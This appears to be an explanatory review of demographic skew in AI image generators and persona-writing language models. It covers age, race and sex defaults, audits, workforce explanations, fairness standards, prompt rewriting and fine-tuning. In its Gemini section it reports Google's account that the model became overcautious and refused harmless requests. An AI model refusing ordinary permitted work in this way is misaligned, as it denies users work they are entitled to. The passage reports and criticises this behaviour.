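A developer can also preserve a skew by testing for the wrong thing. Suppose a system succeeds on 95% of cases from a group that makes up nine-tenths of the test, and on 70% of cases from everyone else. The average is

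0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 70% = 92.5%

which looks respectable even though the failure rate is six times as high for the smaller group. The average also rewards the wrong repair. Improving the result for the larger group by one point raises the average by 0.9, and the developer would have to improve the smaller group's result by nine points to gain as much. Disaggregated evaluation, which reports each group's result separately, removes this incentive.

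The best-known example is a study of face analysis, *Gender Shades* (2018). Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that labelled faces as male or female. Existing test sets consisted mostly of light-skinned people, so they built a more balanced one from photographs of 1,270 members of parliament in three African and three European countries. At all three companies, error rates were below 1% for lighter-skinned men and between 20.8% and 34.7% for darker-skinned women.

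Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test the following year in *Actionable Auditing* (2019), after all three companies had released new versions.

| Company | All faces, before | All faces, after | Darker-skinned women, before | Darker-skinned women, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6% | 0.5% | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 10% | 1.6% | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 12% | 4.4% | 34.7% | 17.0% |

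Raji and Buolamwini also tested Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, and found error rates for darker-skinned women of 31.4% and 22.5%, respectively. The comparison suggests that publishing separate figures pushed the named companies to fix a problem they could have fixed earlier, though it isn't a controlled experiment. It doesn't show that better testing was enough by itself, because Microsoft said it had also expanded its training data.

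Picture rankings have a related weakness, since they reduce every quality of a generator to one number. On public leaderboards, visitors choose between two pictures, and their choices determine each generator's Elo rating, as in chess. Mannering and colleagues simulated such a contest with the choices from their own study. Generated faces that people found attractive finished 124 points above real photographs of less attractive people, enough to win about two-thirds of the time. When the real faces were more attractive, they led by only 12 points. The researchers chose these match-ups to expose the weakness, so the result doesn't show how inaccurate any existing leaderboard is. But a company could raise its ranking by making the people in its pictures more attractive, and probably younger.

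### What developers publish

Developers seldom report enough detail to reveal an age skew. OpenAI acknowledged in its DALL·E 3 system card that the people the model drew by default tended to look white, female and young. The company's much newer card for Images 2.5 gives no figures on defaults, so it cannot be used to check that model for an age skew.

*INFELM* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a study from TikTok, is a fuller test. It examined nine widely used image generators with prompts about subjects such as work, wealth, crime and beauty. Most of the generators failed a version of the four-fifths rule, under which one group's rate should be at least 80% of another's. Skews in who appeared were generally larger than errors in following prompts that named a group. The study measured gender and five bands of skin tone but, again, not age, although the researchers had requested young, middle-aged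 and senior people when they made faces to train their skin-tone classifier.

Reports on language models do sometimes cover age, through a test called BBQ (Parrish and colleagues, 2022). Its questions invite a stereotype, such as whether a grandfather or his grandson struggled with a phone when the text doesn't say. BBQ has nine categories, including age and physical appearance. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 (2025) gave overall BBQ scores, which could hide a poor result on age behind good results elsewhere. BBQ also measures how a model judges people, not which people it puts in its stories.

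### Whether tuning can create a skew

Those who stress data reply that tuning can only select among things the model has already learned. One common mathematical description of preference tuning supports them. If r(x) is the reward for picture x and β sets how cautiously the tuning departs from the original model, the ideal result is

new probability of x ∝ old probability of x × exp(r(x)/β)

Tuning multiplies the model's existing probabilities, so a picture that had zero probability before tuning still has zero probability afterwards. Mannering and colleagues' noise experiment is consistent with this, since the software labelled all 300 faces white both before and after the adjustment. OpenAI likewise attributed most of the original skew in its CEO pictures to the training data, and said the filters only made it worse.

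But selection can greatly change who users see when the model has learned some variety. Suppose a generator draws an older person in 30% of its pictures, and a product makes four pictures and shows the one with the highest score. If the scorer always ranks younger people higher, the user sees an older person only when all four pictures show one, which happens 0.3⁴, or about 0.8%, of the time. With the same training data but a scorer that always ranks older people higher, the user sees an older person 1 − 0.7⁴, or about 76%, of the time. The video generator that went from 90% men to 61% must already have been able to draw plenty of women.

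A better reply is that the scorers also learned from data. CLIP learned its associations from web pictures and captions, not from people's preferences between pictures. Yet when Abdel Magid and colleagues used it as the reward, 36.2% of the people who had not looked white came to look white. The figure was much higher for HPS, which started as a version of CLIP and was then trained on human rankings. This suggests that the rankings added to a skew that was already there.

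In *The Bias Amplification Paradox*, Seshadri and colleagues found that Stable Diffusion followed its training captions fairly closely, which seems to favour the data view. But a CLIP filter had already cut down the collection those captions and pictures came from. Comparing a generator with its final training set counts the filters' effects as part of the data, so it can't separate a skew on the web from one that the developers' filters introduced.

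## The view that the makeup of the AI workforce is the cause

Another explanation for skewed defaults is the makeup of the AI workforce. Developers decide which pictures to filter out, which captions to trust and which groups to test. On this view, developers who resemble one another accept output that a more varied group would question.

West, Whittaker and Crawford (2019) made the best-known version of the argument in *Discriminating Systems*, written for the AI Now Institute, then a research centre at New York University. They wrote mainly about gender and race, and argued that discrimination inside AI companies and bias in AI products are "two versions of the same problem", joined by a feedback loop.

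One of their examples is a tool Amazon built to rank job applicants by comparing them with past hires. The tool marked down graduates of women's colleges and any résumé containing the word "women's". Engineers told it to treat such terms neutrally, but Amazon abandoned it because the company couldn't be sure that it wouldn't still discriminate. Past hiring supplied the data for a tool that would have shaped future hiring, which made the loop a literal one. Image generators learn largely from the web, not from a company's hiring record, so the loop would have to work through developers' judgement.

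In *Empower Diversity in AI Development*, an opinion column in the computing magazine *Communications of the ACM*, Werder, Cao and colleagues argue that developers with similar backgrounds make similar misjudgements and risk building them into systems. For example, a team with little variety in skin colour may not think to check how face recognition works on different skin tones. Their main remedy is for each team's makeup to match that of the people its system affects, which for a general-purpose image generator means nearly everybody. They also warn against "diversity washing", meaning gestures that change nothing. The column offers little direct evidence. It cites two *Forbes* articles for its statements that a lack of diversity makes bias worse and that diversity brings good results, although an online supplement covers earlier research.

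### Four claims within the argument

The argument combines four claims that could be true or false separately:

- Developers from under-represented groups write less biased systems.
- Mixed teams make errors that are less correlated.
- Mixed teams notice faults sooner.
- Staff who notice faults have the authority to get them fixed.

If individual background matters, a 60-year-old engineer working alone should produce a less age-skewed system than a 25-year-old with the same data and instructions. This isn't obviously true, since people often absorb the same stereotypes about their own group as others do. Researchers at Columbia University have tested a similar claim in a field experiment.

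The claim about correlated errors concerns the mix of people, so it could hold even if no group was less biased than another. Suppose n people each estimate something, such as how old a typical teacher looks. Their errors have variance σ², and any two people's errors have correlation ρ. The variance of their average is

σ² × [1 + (n − 1)ρ] / n

With ten people and unrelated errors, the variance falls to 0.1σ². With a correlation of 0.5, it falls only to 0.55σ², slightly worse than the 0.5σ² for two people with unrelated errors. Adding more similar people never brings it below ρσ². A mixed team helps only if differences in background lower ρ for the judgement in question. They may lower it for judging whether dark skin looks right in a picture, but much less for judging whether a young face is attractive, if people of all backgrounds have grown up with the same advertising.

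Noticing faults matters most where nobody measures them. If a company has no data on the ages of the people its model draws by default, someone has to notice by eye that there are too few older people, and a developer may look at hundreds of pictures of thirty-year-olds without finding anything odd.

Even a team that includes someone who notices a fault could be slow to fix it if colleagues don't listen. For *Beyond a Neutral Tool or Teammate*, Duan, Freeman and McNeese (2026) interviewed 30 AI professionals, 22 of them women, giving priority to people in teams where men outnumbered women. One man described a female quality-assurance engineer whose urgent safety concern the team dismissed in a meeting. She raised it again one-on-one, and it turned out to be valid. Another man recalled a team brushing off a woman's suggestion about a model's input, then seriously discussing a similar idea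 when a male engineer raised it ten minutes later. Interviews like these can't show how common such episodes are, and neither story was about biased output.

### Who works in AI

In 2019, West and colleagues reported that women made up 15% of AI research staff at Facebook and 10% at Google. Newer figures are mostly higher, but they cover different groups of people, so they don't measure progress since then.

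The broadest figures on the makeup of the AI workforce come from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of the field. LinkedIn has published narrower figures, including an analysis of about 15,000 companies in 27 countries, reported by Carrier Management (2026), and US hiring data, reported in Axios' *Women are missing out on the AI jobs boom* (2026). WomenTech Network's *Women in AI Statistics 2026* (2026) collects these and other figures, including a federal count of doctorates.

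| Group | Women's share | Source |
|---|---|---|
| AI professionals on LinkedIn, US, 2025 | 34.3% | Stanford HAI |
| AI authors and inventors, US, 2025 | 27.7% | Stanford HAI |
| AI roles at AI companies | 27% | Carrier Management |
| New hires into AI roles, US, 2025 | 26% | Axios |
| New hires as "member of technical staff", US, 2025 | 18% | Axios |
| New AI doctorates, US, 2024 | 17.3% | WomenTech Network |
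| Executive posts at AI companies | 13% | Carrier Management |

"Member of technical staff" is a common title at AI labs for people who do research and engineering, including deciding how to use labeled data. Women's share of these jobs fell from 23% in 2021 to 19% in May 2026, according to WomenTech Network. About half of data annotators, who label the material that models learn from, are women. Axios gives annotators' median pay as $51,000, compared with $223,000 for members of technical staff.

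Stanford HAI found that the ratio of men to women among AI authors and inventors had stayed flat since 2010 in almost every country it covered, though its data leave out China. West and colleagues criticised an earlier estimate based on LinkedIn data, which put women at 22% of AI professionals, because it relied on gender guessed from first names and on skills that users listed themselves. Researchers including Duan and colleagues still quote the 22% figure, but WomenTech Network treats it as a historical benchmark from 2018.

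Figures by race are scarcer and usually cover whole companies, including staff who don't work on AI models. Black employees made up 5.7% of Google's US workforce in its 2024 report, according to HR Brew's *Some tech companies abandon diversity reports as they go mum on DEI* (2025). West and colleagues gave a figure of 2.5% in 2019. The share of Black people among Google's leaders rose from 2.6% in 2020 to 5.1% in 2024, Fortune (2025) reported, and Latino employees made up 7.5% of the overall workforce. If Google formed teams of ten at random from a workforce that was 5.7% Black, about 56% of the teams would have no Black member. The reports count race, not skin tone, so they give little indication of whether darker-skinned people within each group are missing.

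Several companies have since stopped publishing workforce diversity reports. HR Brew found that Google and Microsoft skipped their 2025 reports, while Amazon, Apple and Nvidia still released figures. Microsoft told ESG Dive that it would use stories, insights and videos instead. Meta's last report came out in 2024 and covered its 2023 workforce, according to Gazetteer SF's *DEI is dead in the water after Amazon, Meta decisions*. A Meta spokesperson said future disclosures would depend on "the legal & policy landscape". Beyond the technology industry, Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *DEI in Transition* (2025) reports that the share of large US companies disclosing key diversity figures fell in 2025, with some of the biggest drops in the disclosure of figures on women. Outsiders will therefore find it harder to check whether a company's workforce and its products change together.

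### The exclusion of older people

None of these figures gives workers' ages. The AI Index breaks down authors and inventors by education, sex and specialisation, but not age, so it doesn't show how many people over 60 help to build generators. The people Duan and colleagues interviewed had an average age of 30.4 (standard deviation 3.6 years), so few can have been over 40. But Duan and colleagues recruited them through professional networks, LinkedIn and a crowdsourcing site, so the group may be younger than the industry's workforce.

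The sociologist Justyna Stypińska argues that the industry excludes older people from AI development. If so, developers have to imagine old age, and may rely on the frail or confused figures they know from films and stock photographs. The argument is stronger for age than for race or sex in one respect, because older developers have also been young, while an all-young team has nobody with direct experience of later life. But nearly everyone knows older people well, which isn't true of every racial group.

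Andersen and Wajid, writing in the American Society on Aging's journal *Generations*, want people of various ages to help prepare data and design systems. But they trace the bias mainly to training data. One of their examples is a stock photograph of someone using a wheeled walking frame, captioned "older person walking". A model trained on many such images and captions may draw walking aids whenever a prompt mentions an older person, whatever the age of the engineers who train it.

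### The case against the workforce explanation

The people in AI-generated pictures don't simply match the people who build the generators. Fortune describes Google's leadership as largely Asian and white, but nearly everyone in the Google pictures that Balestrio audited looked white. Men hold most AI jobs, yet most of the people in those pictures were women. Supporters of the workforce explanation can reply that it concerns what developers overlook, and that a mostly male team may be less likely to question a surplus of young women. But if a male workforce can explain both too many men and too many women, researchers can't test the explanation with the pictures alone.

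Critics also point out that the data would be the same whoever used it. West and colleagues themselves discuss Labeled Faces in the Wild, a well-known collection of more than 15,000 face images, only 7% of which show Black people. The photographs came from news media in the early 2000s, which featured mostly white men in positions of power. A diverse team using the same photographs would have trained its model to match the same faces. However, a different team might have chosen another source, as Buolamwini and Gebru did when they built their own test set for *Gender Shades*.

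Incentives may matter more than engineers' age or skin tone. Any engineer who has to meet a launch date and wants to rank higher on a leaderboard has reason to use the standard filter and the reward model that scores best. Companies can also reduce bias without new staff. Microsoft sharply cut its error rate for darker-skinned women between the two face-analysis audits, and nothing suggests that its workforce changed nearly as much in that time. Public embarrassment and better data are more likely reasons.

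Supporters can draw a different lesson from the same case, because the researchers who exposed the problem were women of colour. This fits the claim about who notices bias, but they worked outside the companies they audited. West and colleagues say that Amazon, whose software did badly in the second audit, tried to discredit the research. Independent auditors can at least publish without a manager's approval.

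No employee can speak for a whole group. A well-paid software engineer of 62 may know little about life at 85 in a care home, and a light-skinned Black developer may not have experienced the colorism that a darker-skinned colleague has. One woman told Duan and colleagues that she felt "one of us represent all of us", and this pressure made speaking up harder. People who share an identity may also disagree about what is fair. In 2019, Google appointed Kay Coles James, a Black woman who led the conservative Heritage Foundation, to an AI advisory council. A group of Google employees objected, citing her positions on LGBTQ people and immigrants.

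The workforce explanation can also put the burden of finding bias on the people it is meant to help. If a company relies on its few Black engineers to catch badly rendered dark skin, they get a task that their colleagues don't have, and perhaps the blame for whatever they miss. West and colleagues cite research showing that women are often penalized at work for advocating diversity. Some of the women Duan and colleagues interviewed said that male leaders had dismissed their concerns about bias as emotional or as overthinking. A routine test that reports results by age and skin tone would spread the work more fairly and wouldn't depend on who is on the team, although someone would still have to choose which groups it covers.

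West and colleagues accept part of this criticism. They ask whether diversifying the workforce would "necessarily address the deeper structural challenges" that AI systems pose, and they want companies to change who holds power as well as whom they hire. This makes their position more plausible than the claim that hiring alone will fix bias in generators, but also harder to test, because few companies have changed both.

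### Fair access to jobs

Fair access to AI jobs is a separate reason for a more diverse workforce, and it would still apply if mixed teams built generators that were just as biased as other teams'. West and colleagues write that exclusion harms the people it keeps out of the industry, and that "for this reason alone" the problem is urgent. Typical advertised pay in the US is about $177,000 for an AI job and $80,000 for other jobs, according to WomenTech Network, which draws on LinkedIn data.

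## Disagreement over what generators should show by default

People who agree on the cause of a skew can still disagree about what should replace it. Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham and colleagues (2026) reviewed research on image generators in *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* and found no shared definition of fairness. Most of the studies measured a gap but set no threshold for how small it had to be for a generator to count as fair. Researchers, companies and users have proposed at least five standards for what a generator should show when a prompt doesn't specify a person's traits.

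### Five standards

A generator could match the real population of a role, so that if 15% of engineers are women, about 15% of the engineers it depicts are too. The best reason to do this is that people learn from pictures. Smith and colleagues cite user studies in which images changed people's beliefs about how common different groups are, so even a well-meant departure from the facts can mislead. But this standard requires statistics, which censuses don't provide for traits such as smiling. It also reproduces the effects of past hiring discrimination in new pictures.

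Equal shares require no statistics and keep any one group from becoming the norm. Jin and colleagues used this standard in their audit of nine generators, and counted a generator as biased if a group's share was more than a fifth above or below the equal share. With two groups, anything from 40% to 60% passes. Peinl (2025), in *Using LLMs as prompt modifier to avoid biases in AI image generators*, complains that every study of bias he reviewed assumed equal shares were desirable without arguing for it. What counts as an equal share also depends on how the groups are defined. With two age groups and "old" starting at 39, half the people should be 39 or over, but with three groups and "old" starting at 65, a third should be 65 or over.

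Others want generators to show more variety than exists in reality, to weaken stereotypes. *Generating the Modal Worker* (van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that people who don't see themselves in a profession are less likely to imagine joining it, and that role models who defy a stereotype raise motivation and confidence. Much of that research is about women and girls, but a picture of a 60-year-old learning to program might have a similar effect. Supporters seldom want this for every role, so someone has to decide which roles are desirable. Peinl points out that women make up only 5.6% of prisoners in Germany, and he doesn't want generators to draw more female criminals for the sake of balance.

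A generator could also match its defaults to the population of the user's country. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) gives this as an eventual goal, with defaults "more localized to any one user's particular location". A clinic in Lagos that wants a picture of a doctor for its leaflet, for example, has little use for one based on worldwide averages. Default ages could vary by country too, since Japan's population is much older than Nigeria's. However, users often write about places where they don't live, and in a country where nearly everyone belongs to one group, minorities would almost disappear from the pictures.

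The remaining standard is to add nothing the user didn't ask for. *ChatGPT image bias*, in the newsletter Popular AI (2026), collects complaints from people who want this. In January 2024 a developer asked OpenAI's DALL·E 3 for a child named Kate cooking with friends, and the automatically rewritten prompt made the children Caucasian, Hispanic, South Asian, Black and Middle Eastern. Another user found that a character's ethnicity changed from one storyboard picture to the next. The best argument for this standard is that users know what their pictures are for and can ask for variety when they want it. But a realistic picture of a person has to show some age and skin tone, so the standard can be applied to prompt rewriting but doesn't determine what the model should draw when the prompt leaves those details out.

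OpenAI has used more than one of these standards. In July 2022, according to Popular AI, it changed DALL·E 2 so that the people in its images would reflect the diversity of the world's population. In December 2023, the researcher Derek Leben extracted instructions from GPT-4 that told it to give different ancestries "EQUAL probability". This differs from matching the world's population, because the groups aren't equal in size. Leben and a co-author reported that the rule was gone a month later. By 2025, OpenAI said that its data didn't imply a single "correct" balance.

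### How one output can pass and fail

How skewed a generator's default output appears depends on the standard used to judge it. In OpenAI's 2025 figures, 67% of the people GPT-4o drew looked white when prompts asked for one person and left race open. That is fairly close to the US share, where about 58% of people are white and not Hispanic, but very far from the world share, which *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (2026), an audit of eight generators, puts at around 11%. Equal shares across OpenAI's seven racial categories would be 14% each. Latino people made up 5% of the output, which is far too low even by the US standard.

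Judgments about age conflict in a similar way. In the Flux-1 pictures that Porikli and Porikli labelled, seniors were about a third of the people in low-income jobs and half of those in high-income jobs. If young people, adults and seniors should each make up a third, the share of seniors is right in low-income jobs and too high in high-income ones. Someone who wants to counter the idea that older people are past their best might prefer the high-income result. If the pictures should instead match the real workforce, both shares would be too high if a quarter of workers were seniors.

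A set of four pictures, which many products show at a time, can't settle any of this. Suppose a quarter of the people in an occupation are 55 or older, and a generator draws people in exactly that proportion. The chance that a set of four contains no older person is

0.75⁴ ≈ 0.32

So about one set in three will show nobody over 55, even if the generator meets the standard perfectly. Judging fairness therefore requires many outputs. A proportional generator would produce 20 pictures with nobody over 55 only 0.3% of the time, so chance is a poor explanation for such a run. A generator that always draws a 35-year-old fails the standard, even though each picture is plausible and most people in the occupation are under 55.

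Totals can hide the problem too. Peinl asked Stable Diffusion 3.5 for four pictures for each of 14 jobs. Overall, 61% of the people were men, but eight of the sets contained no women and four contained no men. If each picture had been equally likely to show either sex, about two of the 14 sets would have been single-sex. Peinl chose jobs with known stereotypes, so other jobs might give less extreme results.

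A developer could fill quotas instead of leaving each set to chance, so that every set of four pictures had exactly one person aged 55 or over. But quotas would be worse for small demographic groups. *Who Defines Fairness?* describes a system that multiplies each group's target share by the number of pictures and rounds to a whole number. In its example for doctors, the target for Black people is 5.8%, which gives three pictures out of 50. In a set of four, it gives 0.23 of a picture, which rounds to zero, so no set would include a Black doctor. If the pictures were drawn at random, about 21% of sets would include at least one.

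Audits that check for variety can be very easy to pass. OpenAI made 20 pictures per prompt and counted the prompts that produced more than one sex, race or skin tone, but it didn't report age. When the prompts asked for one person, GPT-4o showed more than one race for 85% of them. If a generator showed a minority in only 5% of pictures, a set of 20 would still have a 64% chance of including that minority at least once.

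Smith and colleagues argue that audits should state a tolerance as well as a target, and should allow for chance. For example, under Jin and colleagues' one-fifth rule, each of five groups should have 20% of the pictures, and anything from 16% to 24% passes. If a generator that was equally likely to depict each group made 100 pictures, any given group would fall outside that range by chance about a quarter of the time.

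### The Gemini episode

Google ran into trouble in February 2024 after applying one standard to every prompt. It switched off pictures of people in its Gemini app three weeks after adding them with a model called Imagen 2. *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, by Google senior vice president Raghavan (2024), says the company had tuned the feature to avoid violent or sexual pictures and depictions of real people. Google had also tuned it to show a range of people because its users live all over the world. Raghavan thought that users who asked for football players or someone walking a dog, for example, probably wouldn't want people of just one ethnicity.

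But the feature also showed a range of people where that was historically inaccurate. The technology site MobileSyrup reported that requests for German soldiers of the Nazi era produced racially diverse groups, and that requests for figures like America's Founding Fathers produced people who weren't white. Raghavan called the results "embarrassing and wrong" and gave two causes. The tuning hadn't accounted for prompts where the images clearly shouldn't show a range. The model had also become much more cautious than Google intended, and refused some harmless requests because it treated them as sensitive.

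A prompt for a German soldier in 1943 doesn't specify race, but the time and place largely determine it. A system that checks only whether a prompt specifies race will treat this one like a prompt for someone walking a dog. Raghavan didn't say whether Google's tuning had altered the model, the prompts or both.

Morris (2024), in *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge*, reported the pause on 22 February, after critics including Elon Musk had called the company "woke". Google promised to improve the feature significantly and test it extensively before turning it back on, and has since restored it. In the early 2026 audit *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, Google's Gemini model readily generated images of people, nearly all of them white.

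Other generators made similar mistakes in a controlled test. In *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2024) asked DALL·E 3 and Stable Diffusion 2.0 to draw people who took part in historical events, and compared the results with facts from Wikipedia. Without any added instruction, DALL·E 3 was right about which racial groups were present 65% of the time. Adding either of two sentences asking for diversity lowered its accuracy to about 56%. When the researchers had a language model look up who had taken part and added that information to the prompt, accuracy rose to 69%, higher than with no diversity instruction.

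This suggests developers can ask for variety without falsifying history if the system checks the facts first. OpenAI also tests for such errors with prompts such as "The founding fathers". It reported that GPT-4o's pictures had the expected traits 97% of the time, up from 92% for DALL·E 3.

### An audit of personas for 41 occupations

The same choice arises when language models generate descriptions of people. Designers and researchers use these invented profiles, called personas, in place of real customers or workers. For *Generating the Modal Worker*, van der Linden and colleagues asked four models for profiles of people in 41 American occupations. GPT-4, Gemini 2.5 and Mistral-medium each wrote 10,000 profiles per occupation, and DeepSeek V3.1 wrote 1,000. The prompt gave only the job and the country, and each request began a new conversation, so earlier profiles couldn't affect later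 ones. The researchers compared the results with 2023 figures from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics.

| Group | Average difference from labour figures (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| White | −31 |
| Black | −9 |
| Hispanic | +17 |
| Asian | +12 |

The shortfall of white workers is probably smaller than it looks, because the labour figures can count one person as both white and Hispanic, while the models gave fewer than 1% of their personas more than one label. This double counting is why the four differences add up to −11 instead of zero. It is less likely to explain the shortfall of Black workers, who were nearly absent from many occupations but still appeared in a few, such as security guard and bus driver in GPT-4's profiles.

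Some results were much more extreme than the averages. All four models overrepresented Hispanic people among housekeepers by about 48 percentage points, and 99.9% of the housekeepers in Gemini's profiles were Hispanic. Mistral's share of Asian biologists was 87 points above the real share.

To separate a general shift from an exaggerated stereotype, the researchers fitted a curve to each group's shares:

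log[m / (1 − m)] = α + β(b − b₀)

Here m is the group's share in the model's profiles, b is its real share in the occupation, and b₀ is its median share across all the occupations. The value of α shows whether a model has too many or too few of the group in a typical occupation, and β shows how steeply the model's share rises with the real one. For women, α was −0.85 when the researchers pooled the four models, which corresponds to a share of 30% in an occupation where the real share is 36%. But women are slightly over-represented in a simple average of the differences and in separate curves for three of the four models, so it is unclear from the audit whether the models include too many women overall.

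It shows much more clearly that the personas vary little within each occupation. In the typical occupation, DeepSeek and Mistral gave every persona the same sex, while GPT-4 did so for 99% of personas and Gemini for 89%. Most of these choices followed the real majority, but in 16% of cases the models reversed it. For example, women are 15% of engineers in the labour figures and 78% in Gemini's profiles. Such reversals might please someone who wants to weaken stereotypes, but they match neither real proportions nor equal shares. A model that makes every chef a woman, when 23% of real chefs are women, still shows no variety within the occupation.

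The profiles also gave each person's age, but the main analyses covered only sex and race.

### Prompt rewriting as a remedy

Prompt rewriting can change a default without changing the generator. A language model fills in traits the user didn't specify, so that "a doctor" becomes "a doctor in her sixties with dark skin". Simpler systems add a random trait or the word "diverse", though "diverse" doesn't help much when the picture shows only one person.

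Peinl tested rewriting on three image generators: Flux.1, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and a version of the older SDXL. He asked each of four language models to turn a short request into prompts that avoided bias. For the job prompts on Stable Diffusion 3.5, these were the ages of the people in the pictures:

| Who wrote the final prompt | Young | Middle-aged | Old |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user, with no rewriting | 45.8% | 47.5% | 6.8% |
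| ChatGPT | 44.8% | 39.7% | 15.5% |
| Claude | 52.9% | 27.9% | 19.1% |
| Llama | 52.5% | 37.7% | 9.8% |
| Mistral | 61.3% | 19.4% | 19.3% |

Every rewriter increased the share of old people, and two of them almost tripled it. Three also increased the share of young people, so the share of middle-aged people fell. Each row seems to cover only about 60 people, so the rise in the share of old people from 6.8% to 19.3% means roughly seven more people. The share of people of colour rose from 25% to between 48% and 57%.

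The rewriters sometimes overcorrected. Mistral made three of four kings of England female. ChatGPT's rewritten prompt specified a female pope, but Stable Diffusion drew a Black pope instead. Long, detailed prompts caused more trouble because the language models flagged problems in requests that left little open. One flagged the gun in a prompt for a soldier with a gun. Rewriting also took about 20 seconds on the university's computers, which more than doubled the waiting time with the fastest generator. Peinl suggests training a smaller language model to rewrite prompts faster.

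Rewriting prompts can also make it harder for users to get the image they want, in ways unrelated to diversity. Popular AI describes a Microsoft Research study in which 1,891 people tried to reproduce a target picture. They did better with DALL·E 3 than with DALL·E 2, but automatic prompt rewriting removed 58% of that advantage.

*Who Defines Fairness?* tries to make prompt rewriting more accountable by having the user choose a target, such as equal shares, US figures or world figures. The system records the target and writes separate prompts for each group in proportions that match it. The researchers tested it on four older generators, including DALL·E 2. In their main test, which covered 30 occupations and aimed for equal shares of light, medium and dark skin, the average error fell from 0.129 to 0.030. They measured error by squaring the gap between each group's share and its target,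 then adding the results.

Two earlier methods produced larger errors (0.378 and 0.335) than no correction, because the generator reacted strongly to requests for dark skin and hardly at all to requests for light skin. The researchers attribute this to captions that mention dark skin more often than light. They didn't check whether the added words also changed clothing, expressions or settings, and they didn't test age. *KG-FairDiff* (2026), which rewrites prompts using a structured collection of facts, does report better balance on age, alone and combined with race and gender.

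### Fairness fine-tuning as a remedy

Fairness fine-tuning changes the generator and leaves users' prompts as written. In *Finetuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models for Fairness* (2023), the model generates a batch of pictures and a classifier estimates which group each person belongs to. An algorithm then works out which pictures would have to change for the batch to match a chosen target. Training nudges the model towards those changes, while a penalty limits other changes. Developers can do this with a small set of added weights, which costs much less than training a new model, but users of closed commercial products can't do it.

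The researchers applied this method to age, aiming for 75% young and 25% old in every occupation. The average result was 24.8% old, though individual occupations varied more. Before the change, Stable Diffusion had generated only old senators. The researchers also had to balance age within each sex and race, because otherwise the model could have met all its targets by generating young white women and old Black men.

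But "old" in this study starts at 39, so a generator could reach the target with people in their forties without ever showing a 70-year-old. *LightFair* (2025), which adjusts the part of the system that interprets prompts, uses the same cut-off. It reduced an age-imbalance score in Stable Diffusion 1.5 from 0.65 to 0.34, where zero means an even split. These methods can change the ages of the people a model generates, but the studies don't show that people of retirement age appear more often.

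Fine-tuning and related methods can also damage pictures. The 2023 study found that changing the model's noise-removing part could spoil the texture of facial skin. This would matter especially for older faces if it smoothed away wrinkles, though the researchers didn't report that. *Efficient bias mitigation in T2I diffusion models using Concept Graphs* (2026) found that changing only the text-reading part or only the noise-removing part produced more pictures that didn't match the prompt. Its own method, which changes both together, reduced such failures by 88% compared with the original model and brought sex, race and age close to their targets.

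The trade-off persists in newer generators. *FairFlow* (2026) compared methods on FLUX.1 and Stable Diffusion 3. The method that balanced gender best greatly reduced picture quality and how well pictures matched their prompts, while another kept the quality but barely improved the balance. *Training-Free Debiasing of Diffusion Models via CLIP-Guided Denoising Optimization* (2026) notes that some methods even out how often groups appear but still draw some groups worse than others.

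## Age in generated pictures

Researchers have studied how often older people appear when a prompt doesn't mention age, and how generators portray them when it does. The most detailed studies cover generators from 2022 to early 2025, and companies have since replaced several of those generators.

### Who appears when the prompt doesn't mention age

For *Age does matter* (2026), Linares-Lanzman, Carbonell Mateo and colleagues tested version 6.1 of Midjourney, a popular image generator, in December 2024 and January 2025. They chose 91 everyday activities, such as taking a break, and made eight pictures of "a person" and eight of "an older person" doing each, or 1,456 in all. LLaVA-1.6, a general-purpose model that answers questions about pictures, then sorted the people into age bands. These are the results for "a person", next to United Nations figures for the world's adults:

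| Age | Midjourney, "a person" | World's adults |
|---|---|---|
| 18–24 | 16% | 21% |
| 25–34 | 69% | 20% |
| 35–44 | 9% | 18% |
| 45–54 | 2% | 15% |
| 55–64 | 0% | 13% |
| 65–79 | 5% | 11% |
| 80 and over | 0% | 3% |

The total variation distance between the two columns is 0.49, so about half the pictures would have to show someone from a different age band for the ages to match those of the world's adults. The shortfall is largest in middle age. People aged 45–64 make up 28% of adults but only 2% of the people in Midjourney's pictures, a gap of 26 percentage points, compared with 9 points for people aged 65 and over.

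LLaVA put 5% of the people in the 65–79 band and none in the 55–64 band, which is odd. Midjourney may draw adults as either young or unmistakably old, or LLaVA may rarely use the 55–64 band. The researchers also replaced pictures that hid the face or didn't show the activity, which could have changed the age mix slightly. LLaVA's youngest band started at 18, so the study can't show how often children appeared.

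Newer generators also seem to favour young adults. Balestrio's mean ages for pictures from early 2026 were 26.5 for Google's and 31.7 for OpenAI's. De Ninno, Melis and Belotti (2025), in *Designed to exclude?*, gave ChatGPT-4o, which used DALL·E 3 for pictures, Italian prompts about everyday activities and got mostly young men. None of the 108 pictures had an older woman as the main character, but only six had a woman of any age in that role, so the study is weak evidence of how often DALL·E 3 would draw older women. Every activity also involved some technology, such as investing in cryptocurrency, which may have favoured young men. One of the few exceptions to the young men was a man who looked to be in his sixties or seventies, drawn for a prompt about having Amazon's voice assistant Alexa read the newspaper aloud.

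### How occupation and sex change the skew

Naming an occupation can reverse the skew toward youth. In *Algorithmic bias in image-generating artificial intelligence*, Messingschlager and Appel (2026) found that generated portraits of people in science, technology, engineering and mathematics showed almost only white men, who tended to be older. This is consistent with the Midjourney result, because the training pictures captioned "scientist" may show older men than those captioned "a person".

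The same job title can also produce older men and younger women. In March and April 2024, Leppälampi, Hyrynsalmi and Vanhala asked Ideogram 1.0 and DALL·E 3 for four pictures each of 85 occupations, which they chose from Finnish employment statistics. In *The Digital Mirror* (2025), they report signs of ageing in the 602 pictures with usable faces:

| Sign of ageing | Ideogram, women | Ideogram, men | DALL·E 3, women | DALL·E 3, men |
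|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrinkles | 18% | 42% | 3% | 9% |
| Grey hair or beard | 3% | 29% | 0% | 18% |
| Either | 19% | 45% | 3% | 22% |

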